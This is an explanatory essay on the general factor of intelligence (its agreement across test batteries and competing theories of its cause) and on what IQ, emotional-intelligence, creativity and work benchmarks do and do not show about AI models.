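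A correlation of 1.00 therefore means that subtests from different batteries correlate as strongly as unlike subtests within one battery. The Minnesota study's method could have given a lower figure. When Kaufman and colleagues used similar methods to compare g from IQ batteries with a general factor from school achievement tests, they found the average correlation of .83 reported earlier. The Minnesota result is therefore a finding about the tests and not just a product of the arithmetic.

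The formula also shows how the estimate can be too high when two batteries test the same broad abilities. Suppose each battery has one subtest for each of the same five abilities. Subtests of different abilities correlate .40 within each battery and .36 across them, while subtests of the same ability, such as two vocabulary tests, correlate .56 across them. The average correlation across batteries is (20 × .36 + 5 × .56) / 25, or .40, so the gs appear to correlate 1.00. Without the matching pairs, the estimate is .36 / .40, or .90.

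Floyd, Reynolds and colleagues allowed matching abilities to correlate across batteries, and found that leaving out these links inflated the correlations between the batteries' g factors. They think including the links is one reason their figures are lower than those from Minnesota. In the Minnesota work, Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues did allow for some overlaps, such as word knowledge and memory span, and they report that relaxing their model further did not lower the correlations. The Minnesota figures may be slightly too high, but overlap between similar tests is unlikely to account for most of the agreement.

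### One factor without one cause

Even a perfect correlation between the g factors from different test batteries would not show that a single ability causes it. Thomson's 1916 sampling model, in which tests draw on overlapping sets of elementary processes, predicts the same result. If the mind had 1,000 independent processes, each subtest used a random 300 of them, and a score were the sum of the processes used, any two subtests would share about 90 processes and their scores would correlate about .30 (90 / 300). Six such subtests would all correlate with one another, even though on average fewer than one process would be common to all six.

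No process is used in every subtest, yet a single factor with loadings of about .55 fits the scores. Subtests in a second battery that draws on the same 1,000 processes will correlate .30 with those in the first. By the formula above, the g factors of the two batteries will correlate 1.00. Spearman's principle would hold in this imaginary mind even though it has no general ability.

Mutualism, in which abilities help one another grow, also produces a general factor without a common cause. *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom, 2014) compares g under mutualism to the Dow Jones average, which summarises share prices but does not cause them to rise. Changing the tests changes what the index means, though two such indices may still correlate highly. If g were a single cause, the g factors from well-made batteries would have to correlate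 at 1. Mutualism allows this but does not require it, so the high correlations fit both theories.

Kovacs and Conway (2019) offer a third account, process overlap theory, which is more specific than Thomson's about the processes involved. They argue that most mental tests draw on executive processes, such as staying focused on a goal and ignoring distractions, and that these act as a bottleneck. Someone who loses track of the instructions will fail a verbal problem however large their vocabulary is, and a spatial problem for the same reason. Scores on the two kinds of problem therefore correlate, even though each also needs its own skills. In Thomson's model, by contrast, processes add up, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

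The bottleneck would explain why subtests correlate more weakly among people with high IQs. Attention holds few of them back, so their scores depend more on specific skills. The theory also predicts that correlations weaken more for working-memory tasks, such as remembering the last words of sentences while reading them, than for remembering a list of words. Kovacs and Conway report that their own study confirmed this. They concede that they still describe the executive processes only in broad terms, which makes the theory harder to test. Other researchers simulated scores from the theory and found that an ordinary model with a strong g fitted them too, so that model's good fit to real scores cannot rule the theory out.

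Kovacs and Conway accept the Minnesota finding that varied test batteries yield the same g, but they dispute the inference that g must therefore be a psychological attribute. They compare saying that someone does well on tests because of high g to saying that someone has a high income because of high socioeconomic status, when income is part of what socioeconomic status summarises.

Studies of child development also provide evidence about the cause of g, but they do not settle the question. In *Beyond Structure and Change*, Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues (2026) tested Greek children between the ages of about 6 and 13 three times, a year apart. The pattern of correlations among the tests stayed very stable, but the children who improved across many tasks in the first year were not the ones who did so in the second. In another of their studies, children aged 5 to 7 trained their attention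 over 30 sessions. The trained skills were much less closely linked within one child over time than across children.

These results count against treating g as a single cause of mental growth, because a factor that describes differences between children was a poor guide to how any one child changes. They also challenge mutualism, which relies on links between abilities within a growing child. But *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* notes that those links can be sparse and weak. The review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* accepts that g hardly depends on which tests are used, as long as they are varied, but still calls the cause of the correlations between tests a mystery.

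These theories lead to different test designs. If one ability causes the correlations, a designer can swap subtests freely and improve the measurement by adding more. Van der Maas and colleagues argue that if g is an index, the best battery is the one that best predicts success in school or work, and that the number of books a person owns might then belong in the score. On either theory, a long and varied battery measures g better than a short and narrow one. Horn's complaint is clearly right only when g comes from a few similar tests.

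### Why one g still allows a ten-point gap

Two batteries can measure the same g and still give one person very different IQs, because an IQ also reflects broad abilities, skills specific to the subtests, and luck. The models in these studies separate g from those other influences.

Farmer, Floyd and colleagues (2014) found in *IQs are very strong but imperfect indicators of psychometric g* that the IQs from six tests loaded between .88 and .95 on g, with an average of .92. If two IQs each had that average loading and shared only g, they would correlate about .85, close to the earlier estimate of .82. About 23% of people would then have scores more than ten points apart on the two tests.

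Real IQs agree less well than that. In the five samples of children, the gs correlated .95 on average but the IQs correlated only .76, which implies an average gap of about 8 points between a child's IQs on two tests. Correcting for measurement error raised the correlation between IQs only to .82. Floyd, Reynolds and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to the mix of subtests, because each IQ gives too much weight to some broad abilities and too little to others. Horn's description therefore fits an IQ better than the g of a long and varied battery.

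A person's scores on different tests can be far apart even when chance plays almost no part. *Beyond Simple Averaging* (Weber, Becker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three tests that each have a reliability of .99, correlate .50 with one another and load on one g. A client scores 115, 130 and 145 on them. Of 75 psychology students and psychologists who judged the case, 58 averaged the scores and put the client's IQ at 130. The composite method applied earlier to Joseph Clifton Smith's five scores gives 137.

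The composite probably overstates the client's g, because part of a high total comes from skills that only one test measures. The best estimate of g is about 132, with a typical error of 7.5 points, so the 95% range is about 117 to 147. The chance that the client's g is above 130, a common threshold for giftedness, is about 60%.

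## What does an IQ score mean for an AI system?

An IQ ranks a person among people of the same age, but an AI system has no age and belongs to no norm sample. News reports still give AI systems IQs. Some of these scores come from giving a system a puzzle test written for people and looking up the IQ a person would get for the same result. Others come from converting the system's benchmark results to the IQ scale. Most of the systems are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and many newer ones also accept pictures.

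### Thirty-five puzzles

The best-known IQ scores for AI models come from TrackingAI, a website run by the American journalist Maxim Lott. Each week Lott gives more than 30 models an online test from Mensa Norway, a branch of the high-IQ society. The test has 35 pattern puzzles much like those in Matrix Reasoning, and people have 25 minutes to solve them. Some models get the puzzles as images and others as written descriptions. The site reports the average of each model's last seven runs.

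In late September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that worked from images of the puzzles had solved all 35 puzzles on a Mensa IQ test in each of their last seven runs, according to a Chinese news report by 网易, *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026). TrackingAI converts full marks to an IQ of 151, which about one person in 3,000 would reach. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 145.

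The reported scores fit a formula of 46 points plus 3 for each correct answer, which gives 151 for 35 correct answers, 148 for 34 and 64 for 6. The online test gives people no score above 145, so a score of 151 extends the formula six points beyond the human scale. The figure of one in 3,000 also comes from the bell curve, not from counting people. A norm sample of 2,020 people, the size of the WAIS-5's, would contain on average fewer than one person at that level.

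In early 2024, one model got only 6 puzzles right, about as many as blind guessing would give, and received an IQ of 64. In a person, that score would raise the question of intellectual disability. Because guessing can produce such a score, a number on this scale is no evidence that any reasoning took place.

On its *IQ testing* page, Mensa Norway offers the online test for practice, while a separate supervised test can qualify someone for membership. Mensa International, which reuses the online test, provides it "for entertainment purposes only". The online test is also a poor substitute for an IQ battery because it contains only one kind of puzzle.

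Because the puzzles are public, they may be in a model's training data, so Lott wrote a second set and kept it offline. The Taiwanese news site ETtoday reported in *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 136 on the unpublished puzzles in July 2026 and Claude Fable 5 scored 130. GPT-5.6 Sol scored nine points higher on the public test in September. The gap may come from familiarity with the public puzzles or from a difference in difficulty between the two sets.

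Even 136 is far above what models managed a few years ago. In March 2023 a Finnish psychologist gave ChatGPT the verbal part of a Wechsler test. It scored a verbal IQ of 155 but could not name the father of Sebastian's children. The psychologist could not give it the nonverbal part. A year later, when Lott described the Mensa puzzles in words, the best model scored only just above the human average. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1, which reasoned step by step before answering, got 25 of the 35 right, and The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reports that it also kept a large lead over other models on the offline puzzles. By June 2025 OpenAI's o3 had reached 135, according to Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025), but models that worked from pictures still ranked lower. GPT-6 Astra's full marks from pictures removed that weakness, at least for this kind of puzzle.

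### An IQ averaged from benchmarks

The site AI IQ, which the engineer and investor Ryan Shea created, gives no human test at all. VentureBeat (2026) describes its method. Shea takes 12 benchmarks and sorts them into four groups:

| Group | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Abstract | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 |
| Mathematical | FrontierMath (Tiers 1–3), FrontierMath (Tier 4), AIME, ProofBench |
| Programming | Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Verified, SciCode |
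| Academic | Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt, GPQA Diamond |

A "hand-calibrated" curve turns each benchmark score into an implied IQ. Shea sets a lower maximum for benchmarks that are easy or whose questions may have leaked into training data. The overall score is then the plain average of the four groups:

IQ = ¼ (IQ abstract + IQ mathematical + IQ programming + IQ academic)

A model needs results in at least two groups, and missing results pull its score down.

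The curves come from Shea's judgement of how hard each benchmark is, so an AI IQ of 131 does not place a model at the 98th percentile of any group of people. Replacing the curves with real norms would be hard. FrontierMath, for example, consists of problems that challenge professional mathematicians, so nearly everyone would score zero and the test could not rank the population.

AI IQ also differs from IQ tests in taking a plain average of scores. Someone who scored 131 on each of four tests that correlate .60 with one another would have a composite of 137, but AI IQ would give 131. The correct figure for models depends on how scores on the four groups of benchmarks correlate in people, which nobody can calculate without giving them to people.

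In mid-May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led the site with about 136. Gemini 3.1 Pro had about 131, compared with 141 on TrackingAI. A person's scores on two IQ tests often differ by that much, but Shea could close this gap by redrawing a curve. By September, TrackingAI's figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro had risen to 145, a gain of little more than one solved puzzle under its scoring rule.

The abstract group now does little to separate the strongest models. ARC Prize's *Results* page gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. One critic quoted by VentureBeat objects to a "complete lack of transparency". That is too harsh, since the site lists its benchmarks and shows the shape of each curve, but it does not publish the underlying data or the exact formulas, so outsiders can't reproduce a score. Another critic quoted there points out that GPT-5.5 scored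 near the maximum on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, but failed half the items on ClockBench, a test of reading clocks.

AI IQ also gives each model an "EQ" for emotional intelligence. Half of it comes from EQ-Bench 3, where Anthropic's Claude judges the models' answers, and half from Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Both produce Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, and Shea converts these to the IQ scale. Because Claude might favour Anthropic's models, he subtracts 200 Elo points from their EQ-Bench 3 ratings. Under the Elo formula, a 200-point lead means winning about 76% of the time, so the size of this correction can determine which of two closely rated models ranks higher. Even after the correction, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had the highest EQ in May, about 132.

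The first MSCEIT scored answers by how well they agreed with those of the public or experts. An AI's EQ combines Claude's ratings of its answers with the preferences of Arena voters. Voters may prefer an answer because it is accurate or well laid out, so the Arena half doesn't specifically measure emotional skill. A high EQ shows that people and Claude like a model's answers, but it is only weak evidence that the model understands feelings.

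### What a total can hide

Abdelkarim and colleagues gave 18 models a set of self-scoring IQ tests from 1996 with 14 types of task (*Evaluating the Intelligence of large language models*). *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the smallest models scored between 89 and 110 and the largest between 111 and 131. The strongest averaged about 125 on verbal items and 103 on visual ones.

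Newer systems have superseded these models, which include GPT-4 from 2023, so the scores don't show what AI can do now, but they do illustrate a problem with giving a model one IQ. A 22-point gap between verbal and visual scores is not unusual. If the two scores correlate .60 in people, those who score 125 on one will average 115 on the other, and about one in six of them will score 103 or lower. The results on single tasks are stranger. Every model scored zero at counting shapes hidden inside a larger figure, and none got more than 20% on puzzles with a missing number. It would be very surprising to find 18 people with average or better IQs who all failed a task completely. Someone who knew only a model's IQ would have guessed wrongly how it did on both tasks.

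The study also shows how hard it is to decide which system an IQ score describes. Microsoft's Bing Chat had creative, precise and balanced modes that ran on the same underlying software with different hidden instructions. The creative mode scored as high as 132 and the balanced mode scored lowest, whereas a psychologist would not give one person three IQs because the examiner's instructions changed.

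### When a test means the same for people and machines

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specifically for AI. They compare this to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, and nobody would conclude from a zero that the robot had died.

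Their technical argument is about measurement invariance, the property that an English vocabulary test lacks between native speakers and new arrivals. Let X be the scores on a test, let ξ be the ability behind them, and let F be the distribution of scores, meaning how likely each score is. A test is invariant if

F(X | ξ, group) = F(X | ξ)

Once we know someone's ability, knowing their group does not help us predict their score. Groups can still differ in average ability.

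Researchers usually check this with a simple model of each item:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here αᵢ is the expected score on item i for someone of average ability, λᵢ is the item's loading, and εᵢ is everything else that affects the answer. If a vocabulary item is merely harder for new arrivals, αᵢ differs between the groups, and a correction might make the scores comparable. A difference in λᵢ is more serious, because the item then measures the ability less well in one group, or not at all.

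Suppose four people and four models take three tasks, each marked out of 10.

| Test-taker | Vocabulary | Matrices | Hidden shapes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 23 |
| Person 2 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 21 |
| Person 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| Person 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| Model 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Model 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Model 3 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Model 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

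In both groups, every task averages 6 and the total averages 18, so comparing averages would show no difference between people and models. But the three correlations between tasks are .80, .89 and .45 among the people, and all exactly zero among the models. Dividing any person's total by three gives a figure within one point of each of their scores. Models 2, 3 and 4 have the same total, but each is good at a different task.

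If a single ability explained the models' scores on the three tasks, the correlation between any two tasks would equal the product of their loadings, which measure how strongly each task reflects that ability. All three correlations are zero, so at least two of the loadings would have to be zero, and at most one task could reflect the ability. The total score is therefore a poor summary of a model, even though it is a reasonable summary of a person and the two groups have the same averages on the same test.

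Real models are unlikely to be this extreme, since models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Sühr and colleagues reply that the correlation might reflect only the amount of computing power used to train them, which may not be what anyone means by intelligence. The models' scores could then correlate for a different reason than people's scores do.

As evidence, the team gave GPT-4 a 60-item personality questionnaire 100 times. One item asks whether the respondent is inventive and finds clever ways to do things. Among 470 people, this item had a loading of .60 on open-mindedness, so open-mindedness accounted for 36% of the differences in their answers to it. Across GPT-4's 100 runs, the loading was .25, so open-mindedness accounted for 6% of the differences, and the item loaded about equally on neuroticism (.24). The team had to drop 18 items because GPT-4's answers to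 them never varied.

This shows that a test can fail to transfer from people to a language model, but it doesn't show that IQ tests do, because the questionnaire measures personality and GPT-4 is an old model. The comparison is also uneven, because the 470 people differ in their genes and lives, while the 100 runs of one model differ only through random word choice. One person who filled in the questionnaire 100 times might fail the same check. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable.

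Researchers could instead treat each model as an individual, but they would then need a representative sample of models, and it is unclear what that would be. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them variants of a few originals, and a sample of near-copies would reveal little about models in general. New models also appear so quickly that any norms would soon be out of date. The WAIS-5 replaced norms from 2007–2008, whereas o1 fell from the top of TrackingAI's ranking to more than 20 points behind the leaders in two years.

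Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, claims to show directly that the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model does not fit AI, but the scoring is too inconsistent to support any conclusion. Accuracy on knowledge tasks is near zero in the abstract but 100% for every model in the results. In the paper's own example, a model answers "The capital of France is Paris", adds a detail, and scores zero because its wording doesn't match "Paris" exactly. The IQ formula requires the mean and standard deviation of human scores, which the paper does not give. The AI judge rated Gemini 2.5 Flash below GPT-5 in all four abilities, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash received an IQ of 121.4 and GPT-5 received 100. A second formula gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 80.7.

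### Rebuilding the tests for machines

Critics of giving human tests to AI mostly want to keep the methods of psychometrics, the science of mental measurement. Sühr and colleagues would use factor analysis and invariance checks to build new tests based on how models actually differ. They also see an advantage over psychology, because a researcher can change a model's training data, run it again from a fresh start and observe which scores change.

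Researchers disagree over how much a valid test requires. Sühr and colleagues use psychologist Denny Borsboom's strict definition, under which a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, considers this too demanding for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute. He prefers an older account, in which a concept gets its meaning from its place in a network of related measures. "Reasoning" would then be whatever relates to memory, knowledge and puzzle-solving in the way the theory predicts.

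Freiesleben would start with the network before writing any questions. For reasoning, he uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, so that "reasoning" means roughly what it means for people. Researchers then write a benchmark for each narrow task, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, and check it against other benchmarks for the same task and against practical outcomes. A weighted average of these benchmarks gives a reasoning score. Finally, the researchers check how scores on different abilities correlate across many models. The theory predicts that models that reason well also have good working memory. If they don't, either a benchmark is poor or the human theory does not fit machines. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is less mature than psychological testing.

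The last step works only if the human theory is right, and it is easy to get wrong. In Freiesleben's own illustration, reasoning and emotional intelligence are expected to be unrelated. But MacCann, Joseph and colleagues found that emotional intelligence, measured as an ability, loads .80 on g, and McGrew found a loading of .83 for fluid reasoning, so the two should correlate at about .66 in people (.80 × .83). A researcher who followed the illustration could reject a sound reasoning benchmark because its scores correlated with emotional intelligence scores, as they do in people.

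If mutualism is right, no single ability causes the differences in IQ scores, so by Borsboom's strict definition IQ tests are not valid measures of one even for people, though they still predict school grades. The network account is more practical because it lets AI researchers use scores without first settling what causes them. Under that account, a good fit between benchmarks would show only that words like "reasoning" are useful for describing a model, not that the model reasons as people do.

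### Reading an AI's IQ

Some uses of an AI's IQ remain valid despite the argument about invariance. GPT-6 Astra's 151 means that it solved all 35 puzzles on the Mensa Norway test, more than almost anyone who tries it. This fact about its performance holds whether or not a model has anything like human intelligence, because whether a puzzle has been solved doesn't depend on who solved it.

The further inferences people draw from an IQ score do not apply to AI systems. School grades correlate about .5 with IQ, so a person with an IQ of 151 can expect grades in roughly the top 5%. That correlation comes from data on people, so a model's score of 151 does not support a similar forecast of how well it will do a job. Sühr and colleagues warn that such forecasts have consequences, pointing to publicity about AI passing the bar exam, which encourages unwarranted trust in the systems, and to three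 lawyers sanctioned by a US judge in Wyoming for citing cases that an AI had made up.

Comparing models with one another is safer than comparing them with people. When researchers have rebuilt a benchmark with new questions, models' scores have often changed a good deal while their order stayed nearly the same. For this reason, Sühr and colleagues accept benchmarks for ranking models, but they add that the order is reliable only among models trained on the same data, which rival companies' models are not. A ranking also fails when models reach the top of the scale. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tie at 151, and any other model that gets every puzzle right will tie with them, however much better it is.

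The IQ scale adds little to these comparisons. Reporting "all 35 puzzles, from a published test" is more informative than reporting "151", because readers can see that the model reached the test's maximum score and may have seen the questions before. It also avoids confusion with other scales that produce similar numbers. For example, the research group Epoch AI gives o3 a score of 147 on an index of capabilities across many benchmarks, but that score is not an IQ and can't be meaningfully compared with o3's 135 on TrackingAI.

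## Do AI tests leave out creativity, emotional skill and real work?

Critics of IQ tests say they leave out creativity and emotional intelligence. Researchers have given language models tests of both, and the models often score higher than people. AI evaluation therefore doesn't omit these abilities the way an IQ score does, but it is less clear that a model with a high score will write original stories or comfort someone well.

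### Emotional intelligence tests

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five ability tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The human scores for comparison come from the test designers' original validation studies, which had 112 to 200 participants per test, mostly students.

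| Test | Source of the correct answers | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | experts | 52% | 78% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | a theory of what causes each emotion | 60% | 78% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test | theory and earlier data on emotional cues | 67% | 85% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, regulation | research on helpful and harmful ways of coping | 56% | 86% |
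| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, management | a theory of conflict management | 45% | 75% |

The models averaged 81% and the people 56%. Memorised answers probably don't explain the gap. The questions in the first three tests are published, so they may be in the models' training data. But the regulation questions are under copyright, and the models led by 30 points on those, more than on any of the first three tests.

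The regulation questions have a different problem. In one, your boss complains about neglected work just after you finish a big project, and you have to say what you would think. People's answers probably reflect their habits as well as their knowledge. A model has no boss and no such habits, so its answer shows only that it can tell helpful thoughts from harmful ones.

Models look weaker on more realistic tests. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 480 items they wrote in English and Chinese, based on the theory behind the MSCEIT. In some items, the model has to recognise or predict an emotion, and there is a correct answer. In others, it has to talk to someone in distress, and the researchers compared replies from pairs of models to produce Elo ratings.

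GPT-5 ranked second of nine models in both languages on the questions with correct answers. In conversation it ranked last in Chinese and second to last in English. In English it won only 1.4% of the comparisons with Kimi K2 that had a winner, though Kimi K2, a Chinese model, had scored seven points lower on the questions. Across the nine models, question scores and conversation scores correlate at about −.1 in English and −.2 in Chinese. With so few models, neither correlation differs reliably from zero, but there is no sign that the models that knew most about emotions were the best to talk to.

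One user in the test had cooked an anniversary dinner, and her husband came home late without a gift, though he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. The Chinese model Doubao put her hurt into words. GPT-5 sympathised briefly, then listed communication techniques. Some people would prefer the advice, so the ratings partly reflect taste. But clinicians also worry about this pattern. *How Can We Make Supersmart Chatbots More Emotionally Intelligent?* (2026), a commentary in Psychiatric Times, warns that chatbots that do very well on these tests often miss emotional cues from vulnerable people and validate dangerous states of mind.

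### Creativity tests

Early studies used the alternate-uses task. *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task* (Koivisto and Grassini, 2023) found that three chatbots beat 256 people on average, but the best human ideas matched or exceeded the chatbots'. In *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* (Hubert, Awa and Zabelina, 2024), GPT-4 was more original than 151 people on three tasks, even after the researchers controlled for the number of ideas. People did better in other experiments, and *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) attributes the contradictions to differences in method.

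The largest comparisons use the Divergent Association Task, which a computer can score. The test-taker names ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. The computer represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it, and calculates the similarity of each pair, which is close to 1 for words used in similar ways and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The score is

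score = 100 × the average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs

Suppose someone names just "cat", "dog" and "justice", and the similarities are .80 for cat and dog, .10 for cat and justice, and .12 for dog and justice. The three distances are 20, 90 and 88, and the score is their average, 66. Replacing "dog" with "gravel" might raise the score to 93.

Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared 100,000 people with models released up to June 2025, using 500 lists from each model. Several models beat the average person, but none reached the average of the top half of people. That second standard is demanding because, if scores follow the bell curve, the top half's average is at about the 79th percentile. Luck also inflates it, since some people in the top half would do worse on a second list. At its most random setting,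 GPT-4 averaged higher than 72% of people.

*Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found that scores on the task rose with model size and then levelled off. Each of 35 models, up to GPT-5.4 and a model with 2.4 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), did the task 700 times, with 26,585 people as a benchmark. The fitted curve turns downwards at roughly 100 billion parameters, but a curve of that type always turns somewhere, and the sizes of the OpenAI and Anthropic models are estimates.

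A more basic problem is that a high score takes no creativity. Using a newer measure of similarity that is less affected by rare words, *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) found that no family of models beat lists of nouns drawn at random from a dictionary database. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026), a simple program that picks words distant in meaning, one after another, scored 94.1, compared with 78.4 for people and 81.1 for models.

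People find it hard to name words at random because one word brings related ones to mind. Escaping those associations takes some of the mental flexibility that creative work needs, and people's scores on the task correlate .32 to .51 with their scores on the alternate uses test. A program has no such associations to escape, so evidence that the task is valid for people doesn't show that it is valid for models. Researchers have to test the two separately.

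Schapiro and colleagues compared models' scores on four word tests with their results on seven benchmarks of creative work. The Divergent Association Task best predicted creative writing, but none of the four tests predicted how much a model's answers vary when someone repeats a question. GPT-5.4, the top scorer on the task, used the word "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. In Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' data, GPT-4-turbo put "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists, while the word people chose most often, "car", appeared in 1.4% of theirs.

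This kind of repetition hardly matters when a psychologist tests one person once. But millions of people may ask the same model for a story or a business idea, and each answer may look original until someone compares them, so an evaluation that scores one answer at a time misses the repetition. More capable models tended to do worse on one of the benchmarks of variety, where scores correlated −.59 with results on MMLU-Pro, the test of academic knowledge.

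### When a model or a majority sets the score

The meaning of a creative-writing score depends on who judges the stories. Schapiro and colleagues used three creative-writing benchmarks. Scores on Arena, where people vote, correlate .87 with MMLU-Pro. The correlation is .77 for EQ-Bench's writing test, which Claude judges, and .47 for a third benchmark, where several models mark stories against a list of questions. In people, creativity and IQ correlate only about .25. Arena's creative-writing ranking is thus largely a ranking of general capability, perhaps because voters reward accurate, well-organised answers in fiction too.

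When a model grades creative writing, a high score shows that the writing fits that model's preferences. Model judges are cheap and consistent, but their ratings may not be accurate. In a preliminary comparison by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, GPT-4's ratings of creative texts agreed with one another more closely than human experts' ratings did, but they agreed less closely with the experts' ratings. A psychologist would call such ratings reliable but of doubtful validity.

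Human judgement is also an imperfect standard, especially for emotions. In *Granularity paradox*, five people labelled emotions with each of five sets of labels. Their agreement ranged from .38 to .46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Adding GPT-5 as a sixth rater lowered agreement for four of the five sets, but never by more than .06, so GPT-5 disagreed with people only a little more than they disagreed with one another. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) describes a study in which people judged some of a model's "wrong" answers on an emotion test to be reasonable.

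Consensus scoring also suits language models especially well, because they are trained to predict what people write. If the correct answer is the one most people would give, a model can earn full marks by knowing popular opinion about feelings. Most of the answers in Schlegel and colleagues' tests come from experts or theory, which is better, but the theories are probably in the training data too. A score of 81% is good evidence that a model knows what psychologists think about emotions, but the conversations in Lv and colleagues' study show that this may reveal little about how the model behaves.

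### A checklist of ten abilities

The Cattell–Horn–Carroll model can help find gaps more systematically. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, including McGrew, 2025) uses it to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper's checklist has ten abilities worth 10 points each, and anyone can grade a system by trying the tasks. The last column of the table compares this checklist with the 12 benchmarks behind AI IQ.

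| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Do AI IQ's benchmarks target it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | explain the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 | yes |
| Reading and writing | find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 | no |
| Mathematics | solve a geometry problem | 4 | 10 | yes |
| On-the-spot reasoning | find the rule in a pattern | 0 | 7 | yes |
| Working memory | reverse a list of numbers | 2 | 4 | no |
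| Long-term memory storage | recall yesterday's grocery list | 0 | 0 | no |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 | no |
| Visual processing | find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 | no |
| Auditory processing | repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 | no |
| Speed | copy text quickly | 3 | 3 | no |
| Total | | 27 | 57 | |

AI IQ's benchmarks cover three of the ten abilities in the checklist. Another three of the 12 benchmarks test programming, which the checklist doesn't list as a separate ability. GPT-5 earned 26 of the 30 points available for the three covered abilities and 31 of the 70 available for the rest. Someone who judged it by popular benchmarks like these would have overestimated how even its abilities were.

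The most striking result is GPT-5's zero for memory storage, which means it could not keep what it learned in one conversation and use it in the next. Developers work around this by giving the model very long documents or connecting it to a search engine, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that these aids hide the weakness. An IQ examiner would agree, since a person who reads the digits off a notepad during a memory test hasn't shown a good memory. An employer might not care, provided the notes are accurate. Whether the aids should count depends on whether the evaluator wants to measure the model alone or a complete product.

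The scores are rough because graders award whole points and may disagree. Nobody has normed the checklist on people, so a score of 57 is not a percentile. Speed counts as much as reasoning because the weights are equal. The models are also old by now. GPT-5 scored zero for visual reasoning, but a year later GPT-6 Astra could solve every Mensa Norway puzzle from the pictures.

The checklist covers only parts of creativity and emotional skill. Thinking of uses for a pencil falls under retrieval, recognising facial expressions under vision, and working out what someone else knows under reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical skills such as movement, one of Gardner's intelligences. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the definition excludes acting independently towards a goal and doesn't make clear whether answering well when prompted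 is enough.

### Whole paid projects

The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) in *Remote Labor Index*, directly tests independent work by AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps on their own. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, its designers collected 240 freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, from 358 freelancers. The projects include architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web apps. Scale Labs, one of the two organisations behind the index, says in *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* that ordinary benchmarks often test isolated skills and so give little idea of how much work AI can automate.

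A professional has already done each project for pay. The automation rate is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the agent's result to be at least as good as the professional's. The table converts the rates into numbers of projects.

| System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
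| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 21% | about 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

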